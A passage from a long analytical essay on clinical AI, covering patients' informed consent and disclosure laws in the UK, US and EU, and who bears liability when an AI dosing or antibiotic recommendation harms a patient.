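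The reply is right that patients need more than a number. But this woman needs to know how a good result was defined and what kind of patients the estimate was based on, and developers can tell her both without explaining how a neural network reached its output. The reply doesn't establish that consent requires a faithful explanation of each output.

Blackman and Veerapen point out that doctors often diagnose a condition as idiopathic, meaning that nobody knows its cause, or reach a diagnosis by ruling out everything else. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. These patients regularly consent to treatment, and nobody in the literature objects, which Blackman and Veerapen take as a sign of a double standard for AI.

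This is a good answer to anyone who thinks consent requires a causal explanation, but a weaker defence of opaque recommendations. Most high blood pressure has no identifiable cause, but a doctor can still say why he recommends a particular drug for it, because trials showed that the drug prevents strokes. When the recommendation comes from an opaque system, he may have no grounds to give.

They also argue that doctors don't need the system to explain its recommendation. A doctor who knows about the treatment from other sources can use that knowledge to explain his own recommendation, while one who doesn't couldn't judge the system's explanation and would have to rely on the system's test results.

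This leaves out the doctor who knows enough to spot a false statement but not enough to choose the drug. A generalist may not know which cancer drug is best, but he would notice if the system's explanation mentioned a liver tumour that his patient doesn't have. Explanations can therefore be useful for consent without being necessary. A doctor who has only test results to go on should also tell the patient so, because she may reasonably want to hear from someone who knows more.

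### What a reasonable patient would want to know

In the United Kingdom, the leading case on consent is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes. When a diabetic mother gives birth vaginally, the baby's shoulders have a 9% to 10% chance of getting stuck. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk, because she thought serious injury was unlikely and expected that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he suffered severe and permanent injuries.

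The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court added that doctors may use professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, provided a responsible body of doctors would support their decision.

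About half of American states use a similar test, which a federal appeals court set out in *Canterbury v. Spence* in 1972. Most of the others require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would. Under that standard, a doctor who never mentions AI may avoid liability as long as few other doctors mention it.

These cases concern the risks of a treatment, not the sources a doctor consulted, and courts have not settled how they apply to AI advice. The sensible reading is that whether a doctor must tell the patient about the system depends on how much it changes her risk. If the system suggests nitrofurantoin for a woman with healthy kidneys and the doctor checks that against a guideline, the system adds hardly any risk. If he relies on the system for a woman whose kidneys work poorly, and it chooses badly for about 30% of such patients, almost anyone in her position would want to know.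 Neither test appears to require him to explain why the system gave its output.

### Disclosure laws in California and Texas

California's Medical Practice Act doesn't require doctors to tell patients that they use AI, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Since January 2025, a separate law, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to label messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written or spoken, and to tell patients how to reach a person. The label must appear at the top of an email, at the start and end of a phone message, and throughout a chat or video.

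The law covers only messages that AI generates and exempts any that a licensed professional has read and reviewed, so the woman's doctor would probably never have to mention AI. He wouldn't have to if he told her about the recommendation in his own words, or if he read an AI-drafted email before sending it. The law also doesn't apply to a system that ranks antibiotics without generating any content for the patient. The exemption is based on the idea that a professional's review makes the label unnecessary, but clinicians miss many errors when they review AI advice.

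Another California bill, AB 1979, would require hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement when they use AI. The July 2026 version, as the Medical Board of California describes it, would not add a duty to tell patients.

Texas has gone further with *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025. It requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to disclose this to their patients, even if they review the output. The law defines these purposes to include recommendations on a course of treatment based on the patient's medical record. The one-sentence disclosure requirement sets no wording or deadline and doesn't mention the AI's reliability or the reasons for its output. It is unclear whether the law covers a doctor who types a few symptoms into a chatbot without using the record.

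Another Texas law, H.B. 149, took effect in January 2026 and is part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). If a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment", the patient must receive a plain-language disclosure by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The required disclosure is that the patient is interacting with an AI system, which makes little sense when only the doctor interacts with it. In *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, the Texas Medical Association interprets the law as covering services in which the patient does interact with an AI system, but the statute's wording could be broader.

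Patients can't sue under H.B. 149. The state's attorney general enforces it and must first give a provider 60 days to correct a violation. Under S.B. 1188, the attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one.

A clinic could probably satisfy both laws with a prominent line on its registration form saying that its doctors use AI. A patient who read it still wouldn't know whether AI was involved in a particular prescription.

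### Rights to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person affected can usually demand human involvement and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

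Lawyers have argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to have an individual decision explained. In their review of publications up to May 2024, Blackman and Veerapen quote some authors who find the right in Article 15 and others who object that the GDPR mentions an explanation only in a non-binding recital.

The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the argument in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian phone company that refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. It held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a formula isn't enough, but telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be. This kind of counterfactual explanation would help the woman check her kidney result.

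She probably can't use this right against her doctor, though, because he makes the decision himself. The court held in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient might try the same argument against a clinic whose doctors accept nearly everything a system proposes, but it is unclear whether it would succeed.

One lawyer quoted in the review relies instead on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires free and informed consent in medicine. On this view, doctors may use AI only after telling patients about its "essential functions". Blackman and Veerapen find the Charter more compelling than the GDPR, but think it rules out only opaque systems that decide on their own. They leave open whether a general description of a system's inputs, performance and training data would be enough.

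A newer right in the AI Act, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right covers only systems listed in Annex III. Software that recommends treatments is normally classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, and the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* confirms that the device rules are in Annex I. Annex III does include systems for emergency triage and eligibility for essential public services, and the AI Act Service Desk gives the example of software that assesses who can have preventive screening. A patient could therefore use the right to ask why a hospital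 refused her a screening test, but not why a system recommended nitrofurantoin. AlgoSoc warns that some operators may avoid giving even that explanation by claiming an exemption, for instance that their software only performs a preparatory task.

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment postponed the date for Annex III systems to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date didn't change. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems, so the postponement may not cover it. A hospital that uses triage software should be ready to answer requests now.

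| Rule | AI was used | What it recommended | Reliability for patients like her | Why this output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montgomery* and *Canterbury* | If it matters to her decision | If it matters to her decision | Probably, if it changes her risk | No |
| California AB 3030 | Only in messages that no professional reviewed | No | No | No |
| Texas S.B. 1188 and H.B. 149 | Yes | No | No | No |
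| GDPR | If software decided alone | If software decided alone | No | If software decided alone |
| AI Act, Article 86 | For Annex III systems | Partly, as an element of the decision | No | Partly |

Patients choosing a treatment would probably find it most useful to be told how reliable the AI is, but none of the laws written for automated systems requires this disclosure.

### What patients prefer, and what disclosure does to trust

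Blackman and Veerapen write that the public trusts accurate medical AI more than understandable AI. The best deliberative evidence supports this. In a study published in 2021, Sabine van der Veer of the University of Manchester and her colleagues held two citizens' juries, each with 18 members of the public who spent five days on the question. The jurors chose between AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in two medical scenarios, but valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy in two scenarios outside medicine.

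The jurors were given each system's accuracy as a known fact, and they were choosing a system for everybody. The woman with poor kidney function is deciding only for herself, without knowing how accurate the system is for her. Higher average accuracy doesn't help her if the system does worse for people like her. If patients care most about accuracy, doctors should tell them how accurate the system is for them, and the juries' votes don't justify telling them less.

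Mentioning AI tends to reduce trust. Moritz Reis and colleagues published experiments in 2024 in which 2,280 people read identical medical advice with different labels. People rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when it was labeled as coming from AI or from a doctor working with AI. In 2025 the same team showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for doctors. People thought less of doctors described as using AI, even if only for paperwork.

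Researchers at Duke University found a milder effect in 2025 when they asked patients about replies to their messages. The patients slightly preferred AI-drafted replies but were a little less satisfied when told that AI had written them, though most were satisfied either way.

These results give doctors a motive to keep quiet about using AI. But the participants were judging hypothetical care, usually from a doctor they had never met, and they saw only a label. Nobody told them how well the AI performed for people like them, or whether the doctor had his own reasons for the recommendation. A bare label, which is all the Californian and Texan laws require, may well be the worst kind of disclosure, because it makes patients suspicious without helping them judge whether they should be. Some loss of trust is also appropriate. If a patient trusts a recommendation only because she thinks a doctor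 worked it out, she is mistaken about something that may matter to her.

### A conversation with a patient the system often fails

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a disclosure that would take 60 to 90 seconds. The doctor says in one sentence that an AI system will assist and that a person remains responsible. The patient then gets a 30-second summary of the system's purpose and limits, with a link to more detail. The doctor asks her to repeat the main points in her own words and offers a review without AI.

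Nobody has tested the proposal on patients, but it is short enough to be realistic. Its weak point is the sample wording. Li and colleagues suggest telling patients that a system is 97% accurate overall but "may be less reliable for patients over 75 years old". A woman of 76 can't tell from this whether the figure for her is 95% or 70%. Li and colleagues would also measure success partly by whether patients' median trust reaches 4 out of 5, which is the wrong target for patients for whom the system is often wrong.

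Now suppose that the woman with the bladder infection belongs to the 5% of patients with poor kidney function. The hospital hasn't yet switched the system off for this group, and it recommends nitrofurantoin. A poor version of the conversation would have the doctor say:

"We use an AI system to help choose antibiotics. It recommends nitrofurantoin, and it's right 92% of the time, so I'd go with that. Is that all right?"

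She says yes without having learned anything that would help her decide. Everything he told her is true and would probably satisfy the Texas laws. But the 92% describes all patients, and the figure for her group is about 70%. He also gave no reason of his own, didn't mention her kidneys or any other drug, and asked a question that is hard to say no to.

In a better version, he begins with his own advice:

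"I'd like to treat this with an antibiotic called pivmecillinam. Your blood test shows that your kidneys aren't working well. That rules out nitrofurantoin, the usual choice, because too little of it would reach your bladder and too much would stay in your blood. We could use the trimethoprim you had last year, but it can raise your potassium, so we'd need extra blood tests. Or we could wait two days for the urine culture, which would show which drugs should work, but the infection could spread to your kidneys in the meantime.

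"Our computer system did suggest nitrofurantoin, but I'm not following that suggestion. When the system was tested on 50 people with kidneys like yours, it chose badly for 15 of them. That's a small test, so the real figure could be anywhere from about one in five to more than two in five. I can't tell you why it picked that drug for you. Does anything about these options worry you?"

He then asks her to say in her own words what they have agreed, and tells her to come back at once if she gets a fever or back pain. His two speeches take about a minute and a half.

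A doctor who has rejected the system's advice could reasonably consider the second speech unnecessary, since the advice no longer affects the patient's treatment. Under *Montgomery* he could probably leave it out. It is still worth including if the recommendation will stay in her record, where the next doctor might follow it.

If the system had also recommended pivmecillinam, he should not use its agreement to reassure her. He could say that the computer suggested the same drug, but that he doesn't rely on it much because it is often wrong for people with weak kidneys.

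The conversation is much harder when the doctor has no reasons of his own. Suppose her infection resists the usual drugs and the system proposes a combination he has never prescribed. He could say: "The computer suggests these two drugs together. I don't know enough to judge that, and hardly anyone like you was in the tests. I'd like to call an infection specialist before we decide." If he can't reach a specialist and waiting would be dangerous, he can still offer the combination, provided he explains the known risks of each drug and tells her it's a gamble.

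### Declining AI involvement

An adult who can make the decision can refuse a treatment for any reason, but it is less clear whether she can refuse to let her doctor use an AI tool when considering it. The Californian and Texan disclosure laws don't give her that right, and the GDPR mostly protects her from decisions that software makes alone. In general, a patient can't dictate how a doctor forms an opinion, though she can reject it or ask somebody else.

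Doctors should usually agree to such a request anyway, since for a common problem it takes them little extra effort. Li and colleagues want patients to have a human-only option "without penalty". A hospital can promise not to treat a patient worse for choosing this option, but the choice may still carry a medical risk. In the invented hospital, doctors working alone choose the wrong antibiotic for 10% of patients with healthy kidneys, compared with 6.8% for the system. A patient with healthy kidneys who wants to decline the system should be told this first. For the woman with poor kidney function, declining is the safer choice.

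A doctor should ask for the patient's consent before opening an AI tool, because he can't forget a recommendation once he has seen it. Some systems, such as AI Consult in Nairobi, run in the background, so the doctor has no chance to ask first. A hospital that can't switch a system off for one patient should tell patients so instead of offering "AI-free" care. Li and colleagues point out that AI may be the only diagnostic tool available in some places, so a patient there may have to choose between the system and a long wait.

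Some patients object only to where their information goes. A woman who doesn't mind her doctor taking advice from an AI may not want a technology company to have her medical history. Her doctor can look up the guideline instead, or ask the AI a general question that contains nothing about her.

For patients who want no AI involvement, the doctor can decide from the guideline, ask a colleague or arrange a second opinion, and should record what the patient chose. The second opinion must come from someone who isn't using the same system. Of 50 patients like this woman, the system chose badly for 15. A second doctor who followed the same system would probably confirm all 15 mistakes, while one who worked without it and made unrelated errors in 10% of cases would get only one or two of those 15 wrong. The second doctor should therefore see the patient's records and test results, but not the system's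 recommendation.

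## Who answers when a patient is harmed

A wrong recommendation can harm a patient even after an honest conversation with a careful doctor. *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), a report by Medical Protection, which defends doctors against negligence claims, gives an invented example. A 69-year-old woman takes warfarin, which makes blood slower to clot, because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. She tells her GP practice that she recently had a short bout of diarrhoea and vomiting. Her blood tests go into an AI system that helps set the dose. The system wrongly recommends an increase, which her GP prescribes. A week later she is in hospital with a bleed in her gut that requires surgery and intensive care. Her INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, is well above the recommended range.

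In the example she claims only against the GP. She could also claim against the organisation that put the system into use and the company that developed it, but she would have to prove different things against each.

The fullest guide to such claims in England and Wales is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under a senior judge, published the final version in July 2026, but it doesn't bind any court. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce concluded existing law can largely deal with these harms without special rules for AI.

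### The claim against the doctor

Negligence is carelessness that harms someone to whom the careless person owed a duty of care. A GP plainly owes his patient that duty. She has to show that it is more likely than not that he fell below the proper standard, and more likely than not that this caused the bleed.

An English court would not find the GP careless if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same for logically sound reasons. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains how the taskforce's statement applies this test to AI. Experts would tell the court what a reasonable doctor would have done with the same task in the same situation. A doctor who didn't understand the tool well enough, or didn't check its output, would be more likely to lose the case.

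Opacity is only a small obstacle to this claim, because the experts judge the prescription, not the model. Illness can change how warfarin works. If the woman's blood result was low, she may have vomited up some of her tablets, in which case she didn't need a higher dose. A careful GP might have kept the dose the same and repeated the test a few days later. The example therefore illustrates unfairness to doctors less well than Medical Protection intends, because this GP had a reason to doubt the advice and could have acted on that reason without understanding the software.

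He would have a better defence if nothing in her history had suggested a problem and the system had done well in tests on similar patients. Relying on it might then have been reasonable, in which case the claim against him would fail however badly she was hurt.

A doctor might also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who has no logical reason for not using a system that is good at finding tumours. Medical Protection argues that this leaves doctors at risk whether they follow a recommendation or reject it. But the same test that makes doctors liable for unreasonable choices protects them when they reject advice for a sound reason, even if the advice later proves right. Their position is hardest when they disagree with an opaque system and no one can find out what it detected that they missed.

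The woman also has to prove that she probably wouldn't have bled if the GP had taken proper care. Suppose her chance of a serious bleed that week was 1 in 200 on the higher dose and would have been 1 in 2,000 on the old one. Nine out of ten bleeds would then be due to the higher dose, so she should succeed on this point. But if the illness was already raising her INR, the chance on the old dose might have been 1 in 300. Only a third of the bleeds would then be due to the higher dose, and she would probably fail even though the GP was careless.

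Courts sometimes relax this requirement when carelessness materially contributed to the harm. According to Clyde & Co, the taskforce saw no reason in principle why that approach couldn't apply to AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists this among the points the final statement develops further than the draft. Lawyers still disagree about when courts should allow it.

Opacity becomes a bigger problem if the alleged mistake was in how the practice used the system. Suppose nobody entered the vomiting. The woman might then have to show what the system would have recommended if somebody had. If the developer kept the old version, experts could run it 100 times with the vomiting included. If it recommended no increase in 70 of those runs, that would be good evidence for her. If the developer replaced the old version without keeping a copy, nobody can run the test. She could avoid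 the difficulty by arguing that a careful GP would have refused the increase whatever the system recommended.

### The claim against the practice or hospital

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it was not careless itself. An organisation can also be negligent in its own right, for example by buying an unsuitable system or failing to train its staff.

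NHS trusts, which run most English hospitals, have a further duty to their patients that they can't pass on to anyone else. If a trust's clinic, rather than a GP, had managed the woman's warfarin, the trust would have owed her this duty. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports the taskforce's example of a trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic tool and can't escape liability by arguing that a defect was the developer's fault. This helps patients considerably, because they don't have to work out which organisation made the mistake. However, the duty is normally to make sure that reasonable care is taken, not to guarantee a good result. If everyone, including the developer, took reasonable care and the system still got the dose wrong, the woman might receive nothing.

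A harmed patient can often show that a hospital was careless without knowing how the model works. Suppose the hospital's logs contain 40 earlier patients who, like her, had recently been vomiting. The system recommended a higher dose for 18 of them, and specialists consider 15 of those recommendations wrong. The hospital should have noticed these errors, or at least asked the vendor for results in such patients before it bought the system. Without the logs, her case would look like an isolated accident.

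A trust that pays damages can try to recover some of the money from the developer, either under their contract or under a 1978 law that lets one liable party claim a share from another. The contract can make this difficult. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026), the Medical Protection Society complains that AI providers sometimes exclude or limit responsibility for how their systems perform. Developers can face the same problem with their own suppliers. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a company that builds a product on another's model may be liable to its customers for a fault and unable to recover the cost from the model's maker.

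Hospitals have few court decisions to help them judge how much checking of an AI tool is enough. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, argues that if doctors can't assess a tool themselves, someone on the hospital's purchasing team owes it to them and their patients to do so. She expects guidance from professional bodies to influence what courts consider reasonable.

### The claim against the developer

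To win a negligence claim against the developer, the woman has to prove that it owed her a duty, that it was careless in designing, testing or describing the system, and that this caused the bleed. The developer will reply that its product only advised and that the GP chose the dose. Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce thinks developers are more likely to be liable when their systems can do more without human input. A claim would be even harder to win if the GP had typed the woman's blood results into a general chatbot. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee.

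Opacity obstructs this claim most. A wrong recommendation doesn't prove that the developer was careless, because even a carefully built system makes some errors. The woman needs to know which patients were in the training data, whether the developer tested the system on people who had been ill, and what complaints it received. The developer holds the documents that record this. A court can order it to hand over relevant ones, but she will need an expert to interpret them, which may cost more than a modest claim is worth.

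Product liability is meant to spare injured people from having to prove carelessness. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is liable if a defect in its product caused an injury. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. This liability is called strict because taking care is not a defence by itself.

The Act was written for physical goods, and the usual view is that software on its own is not a product. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* summarises the taskforce's position that strict liability applies only when AI is part of something tangible. The woman could have a claim if the dosing program was built into a blood-testing machine, but probably not if the GP used the same program on a website. It is hard to see why her right to compensation should depend on this. A barrister at Outer Temple Chambers argues that a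 European court ruling on software sales has undermined the distinction. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the Act.

Even if software counted as a product, strict liability wouldn't compensate everyone who received a wrong recommendation. A system that chooses the right dose for 98% of patients, and does better than doctors, may be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The woman's lawyers would argue that it must also be reasonably safe for patients who have recently been vomiting. She would have a strong argument that it was defective if it regularly overdosed such patients and came with no warning, but a weak one if hers were the only known case.

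### What the new European directive changes

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. Medical Protection explains that the directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI that isn't part of a device. Developers can be liable for harmful updates as well as for faults present at sale, and they can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

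The rules on evidence are the most important change for opaque systems. Suppose the woman lives in Dublin and a new version of the dosing system harmed her after the directive took effect.

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court has to protect trade secrets, but secrecy alone is not a reason to refuse.
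2. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the system was defective. It also does so if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. If proof is still excessively difficult because the system is so complex, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely.
4. The developer can then try to disprove whatever the court has presumed.

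A developer that can't explain its own system could lose at the last step, whereas under ordinary negligence law the lack of an explanation usually hurts the patient. But the patient can't rely on opacity alone, because she still has to show that a defect is likely. If national courts take "likely" to mean more than a 50% chance, the third rule will help her very little. Test results for similar patients would probably be her best evidence.

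The directive covers only products that reach the market after the start date. It doesn't change the rules on doctors' negligence. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made some negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland under post-Brexit arrangements. A patient in Belfast could then have a claim against the developer that a patient in Liverpool, harmed by the same software, would not have.

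### The Alabama heart-screening case

Courts have decided few cases about software and medical harm. Bettelheim cites one from Alabama and reports that the developer wasn't liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 opinion, published on Justia as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, is more complicated than his account.

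After his father died of an inherited heart defect, 29-year-old Joshua Sampson went to a clinic that used HeartWise, a screening program of up to 31 tests. Clinic staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked each result "normal" or "abnormal". His heart ultrasound measurements came back normal, and nobody at the clinic interpreted the images. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later from a different inherited heart condition.

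The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons:

- Under the licence, HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and supply accurate criteria, while the doctors had to interpret the results and treat the patient.
- His widow hadn't alleged that HeartWise entered data wrongly or that its criteria were inaccurate, and she had no evidence of either.
- Her own heart specialist blamed the clinic. He testified that the program was built for people in their fifties and should never have been used on a man of 29.
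- The errors she alleged were errors of medical care. A special Alabama law governs claims about those, and both sides agreed that it didn't apply to HeartWise.

The licence therefore helped HeartWise, but the ruling doesn't establish that such a licence always protects a developer. A patient with evidence that the software's criteria were wrong would have a better case.

HeartWise still faced a fraud claim about its website, which the court revived because there was enough evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's promises there. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, because the lower court had dismissed them without being asked to. These rulings allowed the claims to continue but did not establish that anyone was liable.

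The software apparently compared measurements with fixed criteria, so the case is poor evidence of how a court would treat a large neural network. It is more useful as a warning to hospitals, because the clinic used a tool on a patient unlike those it was designed for, a mistake people can discover without knowing how the tool works. A developer that advertises more than its system can do also takes a risk, even if its contract leaves every decision to the doctor.

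### How mock jurors judge doctors

Judges decide clinical negligence claims in England, but in the United States juries often do. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment in 2021 in which about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. In every version, the patient was harmed.

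Participants judged the doctor more favourably if he followed the AI when it recommended standard care, but he didn't get the same protection from rejecting an unusual recommendation and giving standard care instead. On these results, American jurors might not be as hard on the warfarin GP as doctors fear, although participants generally thought better of doctors who gave standard care.

A 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a more worrying result for doctors who disagree with AI. American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient when the AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong weakened the effect. A lawyer defending such a doctor would therefore want the system's error rates in evidence, and a doctor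 whose hospital never collected them would be at a disadvantage.

Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, discuss the evidence and receive a judge's instructions. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to actual verdicts. The experiments are better evidence that jurors may treat an AI system's opinion as a standard for judging the doctor's.

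### Who should be liable?

Law360 reports that the American Medical Association objected to principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards because it read them as making doctors solely liable for harm from AI tools. The association wanted liability to be shared. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, was surprised by the emphasis on doctors and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

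Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong* that the AMA published its own framework on 29 October 2026. It gives doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI separate responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises the argument that doctors shouldn't have to keep AI from harming patients when they don't control how others build and deploy it. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts. These clauses can make a customer pay for losses that the vendor caused.

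In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limits. The AMA thinks a hospital or insurer that makes doctors use a particular system should answer for that system's harmful errors.

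Medical Protection wants the UK to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, as the EU has done. It argues that this would give developers a reason to build safer systems and would make doctors more willing to use them. An earlier white paper that it supported recommends that AI tools give doctors information rather than recommendations until the law changes.

In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and answer for them. He says that health-care providers are currently liable in most American states. Device makers have focused on the FDA's rules. For example, their trade group, AdvaMed, has objected to extra monitoring.

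Developers state their position most clearly in their contracts and court arguments. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and interprets. The comparison is partly fair, because a developer never meets the patient and can't stop a doctor from ignoring something she told him. But an X-ray doesn't recommend a dose of warfarin. A company that markets a system as able to choose doses shouldn't be able to treat those choices as raw data for a doctor to interpret once one of them injures somebody.

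| Approach | Who would probably pay for the warfarin bleed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor solely liable | The GP, if he was careless | He controls neither the design nor the testing |
| Existing English law | Whoever was careless, or the NHS trust if a hospital treated her | She has to prove that someone was careless |
| Medical Protection | The developer, if the system was defective; the GP could still be liable for his own carelessness | She has to prove a defect |
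| AMA | The developer, or an organisation that required the system, if the GP used it as intended | She depends on the developer being insured and within reach of the courts |

The AMA's proposal relies heavily on the words "as intended". If the GP knew about the vomiting and increased the dose anyway, he might have used the software according to its instructions and still have been careless. A law that protected him would give him less reason to think before accepting the advice, and clinicians already miss many wrong recommendations. It would be fairer to protect a doctor only if he had no reasonable way to detect the error. The AMA gives a good example, in which a system bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results and the doctor can't check what it used.

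Medical Protection's proposal leaves the GP liable for real carelessness, which makes the proposal easier to defend. But both organisations represent doctors' interests, and the financial threat to English GPs is smaller than the report may suggest, because a state scheme has paid for claims from their NHS work since 2019. The GP would still face a stressful investigation, and a GP in private practice would need their own cover.

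Phillips defends negligence as the more flexible approach, because a court can examine what each party did and divide the blame between them. That approach is attractive if the evidence survives and somebody can afford to examine it. Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims* reports that the health department will consider Medical Protection's recommendations and that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, is drafting guidance on AI liability.

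The AMA's general principle is that responsibility should fall on whoever was best able to prevent the harm. For the warfarin bleed, that depends on whether the woman's vomiting was entered into the system. If the practice entered it and the system did not use it, the developer was probably best placed to prevent the error. If the software had no field for recent illness, the developer should have added one or warned its customers, and the practice should have noticed that the field was missing. If the woman told only the GP, he was the only person who could have prevented the bleed.

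### When software renews the prescription

Responsibility moves towards the developer when doctors don't approve each decision. Tanner reports that the company Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has obtained malpractice insurance. The pilot began in early 2026 and covers common medicines. Doctors check the first batch of renewals in each class of drug, and then the system can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving every one.

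If such a system wrongly renewed a drug, the patient might have no individual doctor to sue, and the company couldn't easily argue that it only gave advice. If the taskforce is right that autonomy increases a developer's exposure to liability, the company would also be more exposed under English law. Anderson says Utah is considering shared liability, and he thinks Doctronic's insurance may be a sign that technology companies will accept some of the liability.

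Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient will get paid, which matters if the developer is a young company with little money. But an insurer normally pays only when its customer is legally liable, and a company can buy cover and still contest every claim. Payment also depends on the policy's exclusions and limits.

Insurers could also push developers to measure how often their systems make serious errors and in which patients. If one renewal in 200,000 led to an award of $1 million, the insurer would have to charge $5 per renewal just to cover the awards. It would need the error rates to set that price, and it could refuse to cover a company that hasn't measured them. Many hospitals are too small to apply that kind of commercial pressure. But insurance won't have this effect if the insurer guesses at the error rates, which is quite possible for a new kind of product with no history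 of claims.

### What compensation leaves undone

Damages can pay for the woman's care, but they don't explain what happened to her or protect the next patient. In New Zealand, a national scheme compensates people injured by treatment without anyone having to prove fault, and in return they generally can't sue for damages. A separate commissioner deals with complaints. Under such a scheme, the woman could receive money without a court deciding whether the GP, the practice or the developer was liable, but somebody would still have to investigate the dosing system.

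English health-care providers have a legal duty to tell patients about serious unintended harm, apologise and explain what they know. An opaque system limits the explanation without making it worthless. The GP might tell her:

"The system had your blood result but no record that you'd been ill. It suggested a higher dose, and I agreed without asking why your result was low. I should have asked, and I'm sorry. We've since run it again with your illness included, and it still suggested the increase. We can't explain why. We've stopped using it for anyone who has been sick, and we're checking everyone whose dose it changed this month."

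The practice should report the error to the developer and the regulator, and find other patients who may be taking too much warfarin. A settlement shouldn't prevent this. If the developer compensates the woman on condition that the facts stay secret, other practices will go on using a system that might injure their patients.

Professional discipline has the narrower purpose of deciding whether a doctor is fit to practise. One reasonable mistake shouldn't end the GP's career. If he regularly accepted doses without looking at them, or altered his notes after the bleed, his regulator should act. The engineers who built the system usually have no comparable licence to lose, so pressure to correct it has to come from device regulators, customers and courts.

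### Records that make an answer possible

Clyde & Co advise doctors who use chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they typed, how they applied the output to this patient and why they agreed with it. That is sensible for an unusual or risky decision, though few doctors will write all of it for every prescription. A log kept for monitoring already covers some of the rest. After the warfarin bleed, an investigator would need:

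| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Every fact the system received, with its date and source | Whether the system knew about the vomiting |
| The full output, including warnings and anything the GP had to click through | Whether it warned him to check for recent illness |
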